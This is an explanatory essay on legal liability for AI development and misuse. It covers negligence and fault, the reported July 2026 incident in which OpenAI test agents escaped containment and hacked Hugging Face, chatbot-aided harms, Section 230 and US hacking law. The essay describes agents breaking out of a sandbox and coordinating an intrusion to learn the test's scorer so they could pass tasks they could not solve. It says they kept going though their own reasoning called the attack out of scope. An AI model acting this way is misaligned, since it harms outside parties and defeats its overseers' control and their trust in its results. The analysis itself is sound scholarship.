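# What counts as illegal or irresponsible AI development when no standard exists

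## What does it mean to say that AI development has no agreed standard?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Recent statutes define such companies as "frontier developers" based on computing power and revenue. Their staff test each model before release, and often during training, to find out what it can do, including whether it can break into other people's computers. Hardly any law specifies how careful they must be when they do this. The general law of accidents and crime applies to them, but courts applying it largely compare what the defendant did with what a careful person in the same position would have done. Nobody has settled what a careful person would do when developing frontier AI.

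The question became practical in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke out of a security test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told reporters that the law was simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had faced, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

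Bonta uses "proper" to refer to a legal standard that already binds OpenAI, while OpenAI's reply refers to standards that someone still has to write.

### Four meanings of "standard"

In the widest sense, a standard is an agreed way of doing something. Hurwitz and Lu give this definition in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026), a survey of how American courts use standards in technology cases. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as injuring someone through carelessness.) The definition covers things with very different legal effects.

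A legal standard is the measure a court uses to judge a defendant's conduct. In accident law this is the standard of care, usually the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, and anyone who falls below it is negligent, whether or not they noticed the risk. This standard already applies to AI developers, even without an AI statute. But courts have decided almost nothing about how to train, test or contain a frontier model, so what counts as reasonable care in that work is largely undefined.

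A technical standard is a written specification from a standards body. The International Organization for Standardization has one on AI management systems and another on AI risk management, and the American standards agency NIST has an AI risk management framework. These standards mostly cover how a company organises its oversight of risk, and none specifies how securely a hacking test must be contained. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts and regulators have adopted few of them. Even a well-established technical standard doesn't decide a case by itself. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida suit over a crash involving the Autopilot driver-assistance system, Tesla wanted the jury to see an engineering society's scale of driving automation, which classed Autopilot as a system that a driver must supervise throughout. The judge refused to exclude the document, but the jury still ordered Tesla to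 pay more than $240 million.

Courts treat industry custom, meaning what firms in a trade usually do, as evidence of reasonable care but not as its definition. Frontier developers share some habits, such as running dangerous tests in isolated environments, but if that counts as a common practice of containment, it has failed repeatedly. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

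That leaves the many policies that companies write for themselves and can change. A developer may publish a safety framework, which lists the risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold, or a specification of how its models should behave. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil notes that OpenAI's specification already forbade the sort of thing its agents did in July. He also observes that a developer's own policies govern most of what happens to a model before its release.

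Saying that AI development has no agreed standard means that developers already have a duty of reasonable care, but no specification, common practice or policy is settled enough for a judge to use in deciding what that duty requires.

Hurwitz and Lu call the period before a technology has agreed standards the "pre-standard phase" and think most technologies pass through it. American courts decided the early railway accident cases without any formal codes. The railways' own trade association then wrote specifications for brakes and couplers, Congress made such equipment compulsory, and judges came to treat the resulting requirements as a minimum. For cars the process took decades. AI is unusual, on their account, because governments want standards before the accidents that usually teach people what to put in them. They admit that this contrast is an untested intuition, and one of their own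 examples suggests that the wait for standards can be short. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated medical X-rays in 1895. American judges began to admit the pictures as evidence in 1897, and surgeons were soon advising one another to take them in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves in court.

### Speed limits and reasonable driving

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Lawmakers can regulate conduct with a precise rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, or with an open standard, such as "drive reasonably". The duty of reasonable care is an open standard.

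A speed limit takes work in advance, since someone has to study the road and pick a number. After that it is easy to apply, because drivers know what is allowed, the police need only a radar gun, and two judges will reach the same verdict. But a fixed number doesn't suit all conditions. A limit of 65 is too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty road at noon, and it stays on the sign after the road has changed. "Drive reasonably" takes almost no work to draft and applies to fog as well as to hazards nobody thought of. However, courts must then decide what is reasonable case by case, and until they do, drivers have to guess, so timid drivers go too slowly and bold ones take risks.

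In 1927 the United States Supreme Court set a precise rule for railway crossings. Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, the court limited the rule because getting out to look doesn't help at some crossings, where a train can arrive while the driver is walking back to the wheel.

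Lawmakers could easily make the same mistake with AI testing. Suppose a legislature had ordered in June 2026 that companies run hacking tests only in an isolated environment without open internet access. OpenAI could have shown that its engineers had designed its test environment to meet that requirement, even though the agents got out.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules are worth the effort of drafting when the same conduct recurs often, as it does in driving. Only a few firms train frontier models, and each generation of models differs from the last, so his reasoning favours an open-ended standard. But such a standard gets its content from decided cases, and with so few firms there are few cases. Some of the accidents that would lead to those cases are also too harmful to wait for.

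### The ladder of fault

Failing to take reasonable care is only one way to be at fault, and a fairly mild one. The English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) helps to set out the others. A man kept a haystack near his neighbour's buildings. Damp hay heats up and can catch fire by itself. People warned him repeatedly, but he thought the stack was safe. It caught fire and burned down the buildings. The court held him liable despite his sincere opinion, because the standard was the judgement of an ordinarily careful person.

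Suppose the farmer had done everything right, drying the hay, leaving gaps for air and checking the temperature daily, and it still burned. Under strict liability, he would have to pay for the buildings however careful he had been. But the law doesn't apply strict liability to storing hay. It reserves that rule for activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care, and Weil lists blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals.

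The next level of fault up is negligence. The hay was damp and the farmer never thought of the danger, though a careful farmer would have. The real Menlove lost his case for negligence.

The farmer would be reckless if he felt the heat in the stack, understood that the buildings might well burn, and left it because restacking would take a day's work. In general terms, recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk that one cannot justify, though the exact test differs between legal systems.

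The farmer acts with knowledge if smoke is already rising and he is practically certain that the buildings will burn. He doesn't want them to burn, but his hay is insured and he walks away. Intent is the highest level of fault. The farmer acts with intent if he stacks damp hay beside the buildings because he wants them to burn down.

The fire and the loss are the same at every level of fault, but from recklessness upward a court has to establish what the defendant knew, disregarded or intended. This is hard with one farmer and harder in a company, where the employee who notices the danger may not be the one who decides whether to act on it.

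### Lawsuits, penalties and crimes

The rung matters because it determines who can act. Under civil liability, the injured party can sue. The neighbour gets money for his buildings if he shows that his version is more likely than not to be true, and he usually has to prove only negligence.

A public authority imposes regulatory penalties, and can often do so before anyone has been harmed. An inspector might fine the farmer for stacking hay too close to a boundary, even if it never caught fire. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which usually includes proving the defendant's mental state, and the sentence can be prison. An arson charge would fail against a farmer who never considered that damp hay might catch fire.

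California has brought a civil suit against OpenAI. The state is seeking a court order against the conduct it complains of and penalties of $2,500 per violation, as IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face, the obvious party to claim compensation, showed no inclination to sue when Weil wrote about the case in July.

All of this concerns illegal conduct, meaning conduct that breaches a duty a court or agency can enforce. "Irresponsible" is a broader term. Negligence law makes carelessness unlawful, but usually only once somebody has suffered damage. If Menlove's haystack had cooled without catching fire, his neighbours could have called him irresponsible but would have had nothing to sue for. Conduct can also be illegal without being irresponsible in any serious sense, as when a careful firm files a compulsory report a day late.

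Public argument about AI often blurs "illegal" and "irresponsible". In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office relayed a coalition's charge that the company had failed to "responsibly test and deploy" its technology. That phrase alone does not identify an offence. A company can also do more than the law requires. Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to publish its detailed account of the July events.

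### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are military orders that set out when and how troops may use force. They can be stricter than the law of war but never looser, so a soldier may have to hold fire on a target he could legally shoot.

Security testers borrowed the phrase for the written agreement they make with a company that hires them to attack its own network. The agreement sets out which machines they may touch, which methods are off limits and whom to call if something breaks. It matters legally because it records the owner's permission, without which the attack would be a crime.

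The phrase also applies to an AI agent under test, which has a scope too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent in the July intrusion described the attack on Hugging Face in its recorded reasoning as "potentially outside intended scope", but the attack continued.

A looser use of the term covers limits that developers might accept on development itself, such as what they must test before a training run continues and when they must stop. The analogy is weaker here because a commander can give orders and a network's owner can give permission, but nobody yet has either kind of authority over frontier developers. The agreement that major AI companies signed at the White House in the autumn of 2026 is not binding, and outsiders such as Hugging Face had not agreed to any scope.

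### The Hugging Face intrusion

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off to find the upper limit of its models' abilities. In early July, the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it did not plan to release.

Containment failed, and agents had reached the internet by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said the agents had run code on 41 servers, accessed credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The research model drove most of the activity. IBTimes UK reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently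 linked to such tests.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. Its staff linked the alert to the intrusion the next day and informed Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI has since called the episode a "warning shot".

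The best evidence on scale comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For this investigation, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI without pay. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, all meant to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that agents could pass tasks they could not solve. OpenAI reported that 198 of the tasks had never been answered correctly by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

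However, the outside investigation has a gap that makes fault harder to judge. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and it could redact non-public information from their report. Most of the information about what OpenAI knew beforehand therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

According to that account, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They took the system offline and put fixes in place, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI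 says that the leaders handling the July response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents, and concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), wrote that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them. According to a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished, the company had also ignored employees' concerns about security in model testing.

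In its suit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026), which is a claim about what people at OpenAI were aware of. It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), which is a claim about what they ought to have been aware of. The complaint adds that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, against 27 incidents it had reported publicly. IBTimes UK points out that this is not a count of successful attacks. No court has yet tested the allegations.

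## When is the use of AI illegal misuse, and when does the developer answer for it?

California's suit concerns what OpenAI's own agents did during a test, but more often a customer uses an AI model to do harm. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general offence of "AI misuse", so a prosecutor has to find an offence that fits what the customer did.

Misuse of AI is often illegal under laws that predate it. In 2024 federal prosecutors in New York charged a musician, Michael Smith, with wire fraud. They said he had generated hundreds of thousands of songs with AI and set automated accounts to play them, collecting more than $10 million in royalties. Generating and uploading songs is legal, but Smith allegedly deceived streaming services about who was listening. Similarly, a caller who imitates a child's voice to frighten a parent into sending money commits fraud whether he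 uses software or his own voice.

Ordinary criminal law does not cover some harmful uses of AI, and legislators have begun to ban those one at a time. Developers' usage policies for customers prohibit more than the law does.

### Bans on particular uses

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. This includes "digital forgeries", meaning software-made or software-altered images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

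The Act punishes publishing, so someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it to himself does not break it. It covers only "intimate" images, which roughly means those showing nudity, sexual acts or sexual fluids, so most bikini pictures are left out. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* points out that victims also cannot claim damages under the Act. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act and sent it to the House. That bill would let victims collect $150,000 to $250,000 from individuals who knowingly produce or distribute such forgeries.

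The EU's AI Act has a broader list. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited companies from selling or using AI for eight practices. A system may not manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm. The article also bans using AI to rank people by their social behaviour, predict crimes from personality alone, build face-recognition databases by scraping the internet, read emotions at work or school, or infer traits such as race or religion from biometric data, and it bans live facial recognition by police in public places. Several bans have exceptions. The ban on manipulation covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a supplier can break it without meaning to. Fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 extends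 the list, from 2 December 2026, to AI-made intimate imagery of people who have not consented and to child sexual abuse material.

Minnesota regulates suppliers directly. On 1 August 2026 it banned apps and websites that let users generate non-consensual sexualised images, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had sued to block the law a few days earlier. Its complaint said that kindergarten teachers could use Grok's image generator to make dinosaur colouring pages, and the state replied in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) that the ban does not cover such images.

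In September a federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend the law while the case continues (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). He cited a study which found that an AI editing tool on a social media site had produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in its first 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children. He has not yet decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. If the ban survives, it will be a fixed rule, like a speed limit, and a Minnesota court will not have to ask what a careful supplier would have done.

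### Usage policies

OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 and Anthropic's of September 2025 overlap heavily. Both forbid customers to use the companies' models to develop weapons, hack maliciously or make sexual images of people without their consent. But OpenAI bars political campaigning, while Anthropic bars it only when it is deceptive, disrupts elections or targets particular voters. A campaign worker who asks for an honest leaflet addressed to everyone in town therefore breaks OpenAI's policy but not Anthropic's, and breaks no law. The companies also differ on legal and medical advice. OpenAI forbids tailored advice unless a licensed professional is involved. Anthropic treats such advice as a high-risk use, and asks businesses that offer it to consumers to have a professional review the output and to disclose that it comes from AI.

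A usage policy binds a customer as part of a contract. The company can close his account and, in principle, sue him, but nobody can prosecute him merely for breaking the policy. Even the contract may not bind him if he never validly accepted it. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy suit over Grok, xAI cited a clause in its terms that sends disputes to Texas, but the court found the notice of those terms too faint to bind the user, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*. Everyone agreed that the case would have moved if the user had validly accepted the terms, the law professor Eric Goldman explains in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*. A Connecticut court reached the opposite result for X, Musk's social media platform, whose homepage linked to the terms in bright blue (Goldman 2025, *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld*).

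A policy also cannot bind someone who never agreed to it. One plaintiff in a California suit against xAI is not alleged to be an X user. According to KQED, she says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor.

A usage policy can also count against the developer that wrote it, because forbidding customers to plan violence shows that the developer expected some of them to try.

### Answering for someone else's crime

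If a customer uses a general-purpose model to help commit a crime, the victim may want to sue the developer, which has more money than the customer and may have been able to prevent the crime. One ground is negligence, for which the victim must show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm and that the developer should have foreseen harm of this general kind, though not the particular victim or day.

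The developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts often accept that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't put all the blame on the thief, because the risk of theft is why careful hotels check names.

Courts are more reluctant to make anyone warn the police or a victim about what another person might do. The famous exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A Florida appeal court declined to follow it in 1991.

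The other ground is aiding and abetting, which requires a guilty mind. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a woman lived with a burglar and kept the accounts for his sales of stolen goods. He killed a man during a burglary. She knew nothing about the killing, but the court held her liable for it because she knew she was helping a criminal enterprise and violence was a foreseeable result.

The Supreme Court built on that case in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism statute. The group had recruited on their sites, and their algorithms had recommended its videos. The companies knew in general terms that the group used their sites, but the court unanimously ruled for them. It held that aiding and abetting means consciously and culpably taking part in a wrong to help it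 succeed, and that the companies had not done this merely by treating the Islamic State like any other user and failing to stop it. The decision interprets one federal statute, but the court drew on the general law of aiding and abetting, so its reasoning is also relevant to aiding-and-abetting claims under other laws.

AI developers can use most of that reasoning, since they too offer the same service to everyone. But a chatbot composes an answer to one person's question, which is more direct and specific help than Twitter gave anyone. Even so, a plaintiff usually won't be able to point to anyone at the company who knew about that help.

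Suppose a chemistry student preparing for an exam asks an AI how ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze, poisons the body and how soon symptoms appear. A man who plans to kill his business partner asks the same question in the same words and gets the same answer. The student has done nothing wrong, but the man has broken the usage policy. That breach matters little compared with the murder he commits if he carries out his plan.

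The developer is probably not liable in either case. It did not knowingly help a killer. It could foresee that somebody among hundreds of millions of users would ask for such a reason, but refusing to answer would withhold the information from every student and nurse who asked, and would barely slow down a killer who could find it in a textbook.

Now suppose the poisoner had written the day before that he wanted his partner dead, and then asked how to hide the taste in coffee. No student needs that answer, so a refusal would harm no legitimate user, and the danger is now specific. A jury could well find it negligent to release a model that answers. Aiding and abetting would still be hard to prove if no employee had seen the conversation. But if the developer's monitoring had flagged it and a reviewer had read it and left the account open, someone would have known of the danger. The developer's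 legal position would then be much worse, even though it had done more than a company that monitors nothing. This gives developers a reason not to monitor, and the problem is worse while nobody has settled how much monitoring reasonable care requires.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded five at Florida State University. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court on 10 May 2026. According to her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Ikner uploaded photographs of his guns, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how to use them. According to WLRN's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role* (2026), he also asked when the student union was busiest and how many victims it would take to make the news.

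Vandana Joshi, the widow, claims that ChatGPT was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn the public of dangers it knew about, and that it rushed the product to market. She argues that the conversations, taken together, "would have led any thinking human" to expect an attack, and that the system should have flagged them for a person to review. Her case resembles the second version of the poisoner more than the first, because it relies on the pattern of the conversations, and the individual answers may have been harmless.

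OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual responses that anyone could find on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal. In court, it has argued that it could not have known what the FSU gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of facts and that ChatGPT is not legally a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

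Causation is a weak point for Joshi. The complaint emphasizes ChatGPT's instructions for loading and firing the shotgun, but it also alleges that the shotgun failed to fire and that the gunman switched to a handgun, so those instructions caused no deaths. Her stronger evidence is the advice about the handgun, the question about the busiest hour and the failure to alert anyone.

"Could not have known" is a better defence for OpenAI here than it might be in the case of the alleged shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had flagged that person's account in 2025 but did not go to the police. Joshi says OpenAI's system failed to raise such a warning in this case.

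No court has yet decided whether any of the Florida claims can go to trial. The plaintiffs amended their suits, and in November 2026 OpenAI again moved to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Separately, Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and filed a civil suit against it. In the civil suit, he has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

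### St. Clair v. xAI

Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. She says that X users asked Grok to undress her in photographs, including one taken when she was 14, and that Grok posted the results publicly. Her nine claims include negligence, defective design and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI over explicit photos*.

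St. Clair's case avoids the main difficulty in Joshi's, which is that a gunman in Florida caused the deaths after the chatbot answered him. Here the image itself is the injury, and Grok both made and published it. St. Clair also says she reported the images to X, that X first found no violation and later promised not to allow images of her without her consent, and that more followed. If she proves this, xAI will find it hard to argue that it could not foresee the harm. Its own usage policy already forbade users to depict people pornographically.

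So far, though, the parties have mostly fought over where to hold the trial. xAI moved St. Clair's case to federal court and sued her in Texas on the same day, claiming that its terms required her to sue there. According to Fortune (2026), she replied that the terms are irrelevant because she is suing over images other people made of her, not over her own use of X. In January, the New York judge denied her an immediate order against further images, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). By July, the same court had ordered her case moved to Texas and refused to delay the transfer while she sought relief from an appeals court. In October, a Texas judge declined to dismiss xAI's suit against her, according to Clough's *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether xAI is liable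 for the images.

A similar proposed class action is going ahead in California, where a judge refused in September to pause it or send it to Texas (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

### Section 230 and free speech

Even a careless developer may have a defence. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protection is strong enough that in 2025 a New York appeal court used it to dismiss claims that social media algorithms had radicalised the gunman who killed ten people at a Buffalo supermarket. The court warned that a contrary ruling could "result in the end of the Internet as we know it", as quoted in Hogan Lovells' *A win for online speech in Patterson v. Meta*.

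Those algorithms recommended other people's posts, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies. The statute does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, and both Joshi and St. Clair rely on this. St. Clair's lawyers argue that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation", according to The Verge. A developer can respond that its model rearranges other people's text and pictures, and only when a user tells it to.

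Courts often ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. xAI looks exposed to liability under that test, because the user supplied an innocent photograph and Grok supplied the undressed body. OpenAI would have a better argument where ChatGPT repeated a fact from a gun manual, though even then the model chose the words. Baldocchi writes that Section 230 protects platforms offering generative AI, but the two legislators who drafted it have said it does not. A lawsuit by three Tennessee teenagers who say Grok turned their photographs into abuse material also tests this question (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*).

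Whether free speech law protects a chatbot's output is just as unsettled. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her claims proceed. Conway ruled that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* singles out that last phrase.

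The free-speech group FIRE urged an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that assembling words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever technology does it. A Georgia judge seemed to lean that way in *Walters v. OpenAI*, according to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*. Garcia's case settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could rule. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defense against Joshi, who replied that the amendment cannot protect the company's conduct.

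Even if chatbot output is speech, either side could still win. In 1991 a federal appeal court rejected a claim by two readers who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that publishers have no duty to check the facts in the books they sell. In 1997 another appeal court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which a murderer had followed closely. That publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, so Joshi will have to persuade a court that carelessness is enough to make it liable.

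## Is it a crime when an AI agent breaks into a computer and nobody told it to?

Nobody seems to have wanted the break-in at Hugging Face, unlike the shooting in Florida or the undressed pictures on X. OpenAI called it evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", the Los Angeles Times reported. The company meant this as a warning, but the absence of human direction is also close to a complete defence under American hacking law, which mostly punishes people who intended to get in.

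Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July events, they read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would still not look for a charge in the main federal hacking statute as it now stands. Johnson (2026) quotes both men in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Both can be right, because Ohm's substitution adds a person who knew what he was doing, which a prosecutor would not have in the actual case.

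### Four federal offences

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (18 U.S.C. 1030), protects nearly every computer connected to the internet. Four of its offences could apply to a break-in by an AI agent.

| Clause | Conduct | Mental state for getting in | Mental state for the damage | Usual maximum, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtaining information | Intent | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 if done for gain or to commit another crime |
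| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program, code or command that damages a computer | No access needed | Intent | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage | Intent | Recklessness | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intent | None | 1 year |

Clause (a)(2) best fits what the agents did at Hugging Face, because they copied private code and data. But the prosecution would have to prove that a defendant got in intentionally. Johnson notes that Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant "was aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized". OpenAI says its staff connected the intrusion with their own test a week after it had ended. Unless evidence from inside the company contradicts that, nobody there was aware of those facts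 during the intrusion.

Clause (a)(5)(A) doesn't mention access, so prosecutors can use it against someone who writes a virus but never logs in to a victim's computer. However, the person must intend the damage, and OpenAI's staff intended to measure what their models could do.

Subsection (a)(5)(C) applies even if the defendant did not foresee any damage, but the access must still be intentional. The Act defines damage as impairment of data or a system, so copying a file may not count, but whatever the victim spends on investigation and repair counts as loss.

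### The recklessness argument

Some lawyers think (a)(5)(B) already covers reckless developers. A law firm's note on Mondaq says the clause has "a built-in recklessness standard". A prosecutor could argue that a company disregarded a known risk if it switched off the safeguards on a model that was good at exploiting software and left it some internet access.

OpenAI may well have acted recklessly, but this offence also requires intentional access. A defendant commits it if he "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". For the damage, Congress required intent in (a)(5)(A), recklessness in (a)(5)(B) and no particular mental state in (a)(5)(C). It kept "intentionally accesses" in both clauses that mention access, so the requirement is hard to dismiss as an oversight.

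A burglar who climbs into an office at night and stumbles into a shelf of equipment is the physical equivalent of the hacker in (a)(5)(B), because he intended to enter and was reckless about the damage. The case is different if a demolition firm is testing a self-driving wrecking machine on its own derelict building, with the brakes off to see how hard it can hit, and the machine rolls through a fence into the same office. The firm may have been very reckless, but nobody intentionally entered the office.

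An owner may have his own property attacked, and that intention doesn't become a guilty one if the attack reaches someone else's property. A prosecutor might reply that OpenAI did intend its agents to break into computers, since that was the whole test. But OpenAI intended them to break into its own computers, just as the demolition firm intended its machine to wreck its own building.

The law firm relies on two precedents. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. An appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991 even though he hadn't meant to do damage, because the statute at that time required intent for the access but not for the harm. The case shows that a programmer can be guilty without steering each step of his program. But Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, and prosecutors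 would struggle to prove that OpenAI wanted the same. The other precedent, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), is a civil case about a remote software update that Porsche chose to send to its customers' cars and that caused unintended damage. No court has yet ruled on how the Act applies to a frontier model.

### How a company comes to know something

A company has no mind, so courts attribute to it what its staff knew and intended. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had given sugar shippers illegal discounts. Under the rule that grew out of that case, a company is guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it in the course of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This is true even if the employee is junior and the company had forbidden what he did.

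Some courts also add together what different employees knew and attribute it all to the company. In 1987 an appeal court let a jury do this with a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. If one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank counted as knowing both. Other courts have doubted that a company's intent can be established by combining employees' states of mind in the same way.

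Combining what OpenAI's staff knew would help a prosecutor somewhat. Between them, the people who saw the warning signs in May and June and those who resumed the tests in July knew that the agents could get out. But they could have known that without knowing that the agents would enter someone else's computers, let alone intending it.

American law generally treats software as a tool. An AI agent is not an employee, and despite the name it is not a legal agent, meaning a person or company that agrees to act for another. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a complaint saying that some agents, in their recorded reasoning, described the July conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written those words, they would be strong evidence of a guilty mind, which the law would attribute to OpenAI. When software produces them, they are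 evidence of what happened, but no settled rule makes them count as OpenAI's knowledge.

Under federal law, anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if he did it himself is as guilty as if he had done it. This would cover a criminal who uses an AI agent to attack a bank, but the law still requires someone to act willfully.

The law also accepts wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they believe that something is very probably true and deliberately avoid finding out. The Supreme Court said in 2011 that recklessness about the fact is not enough.

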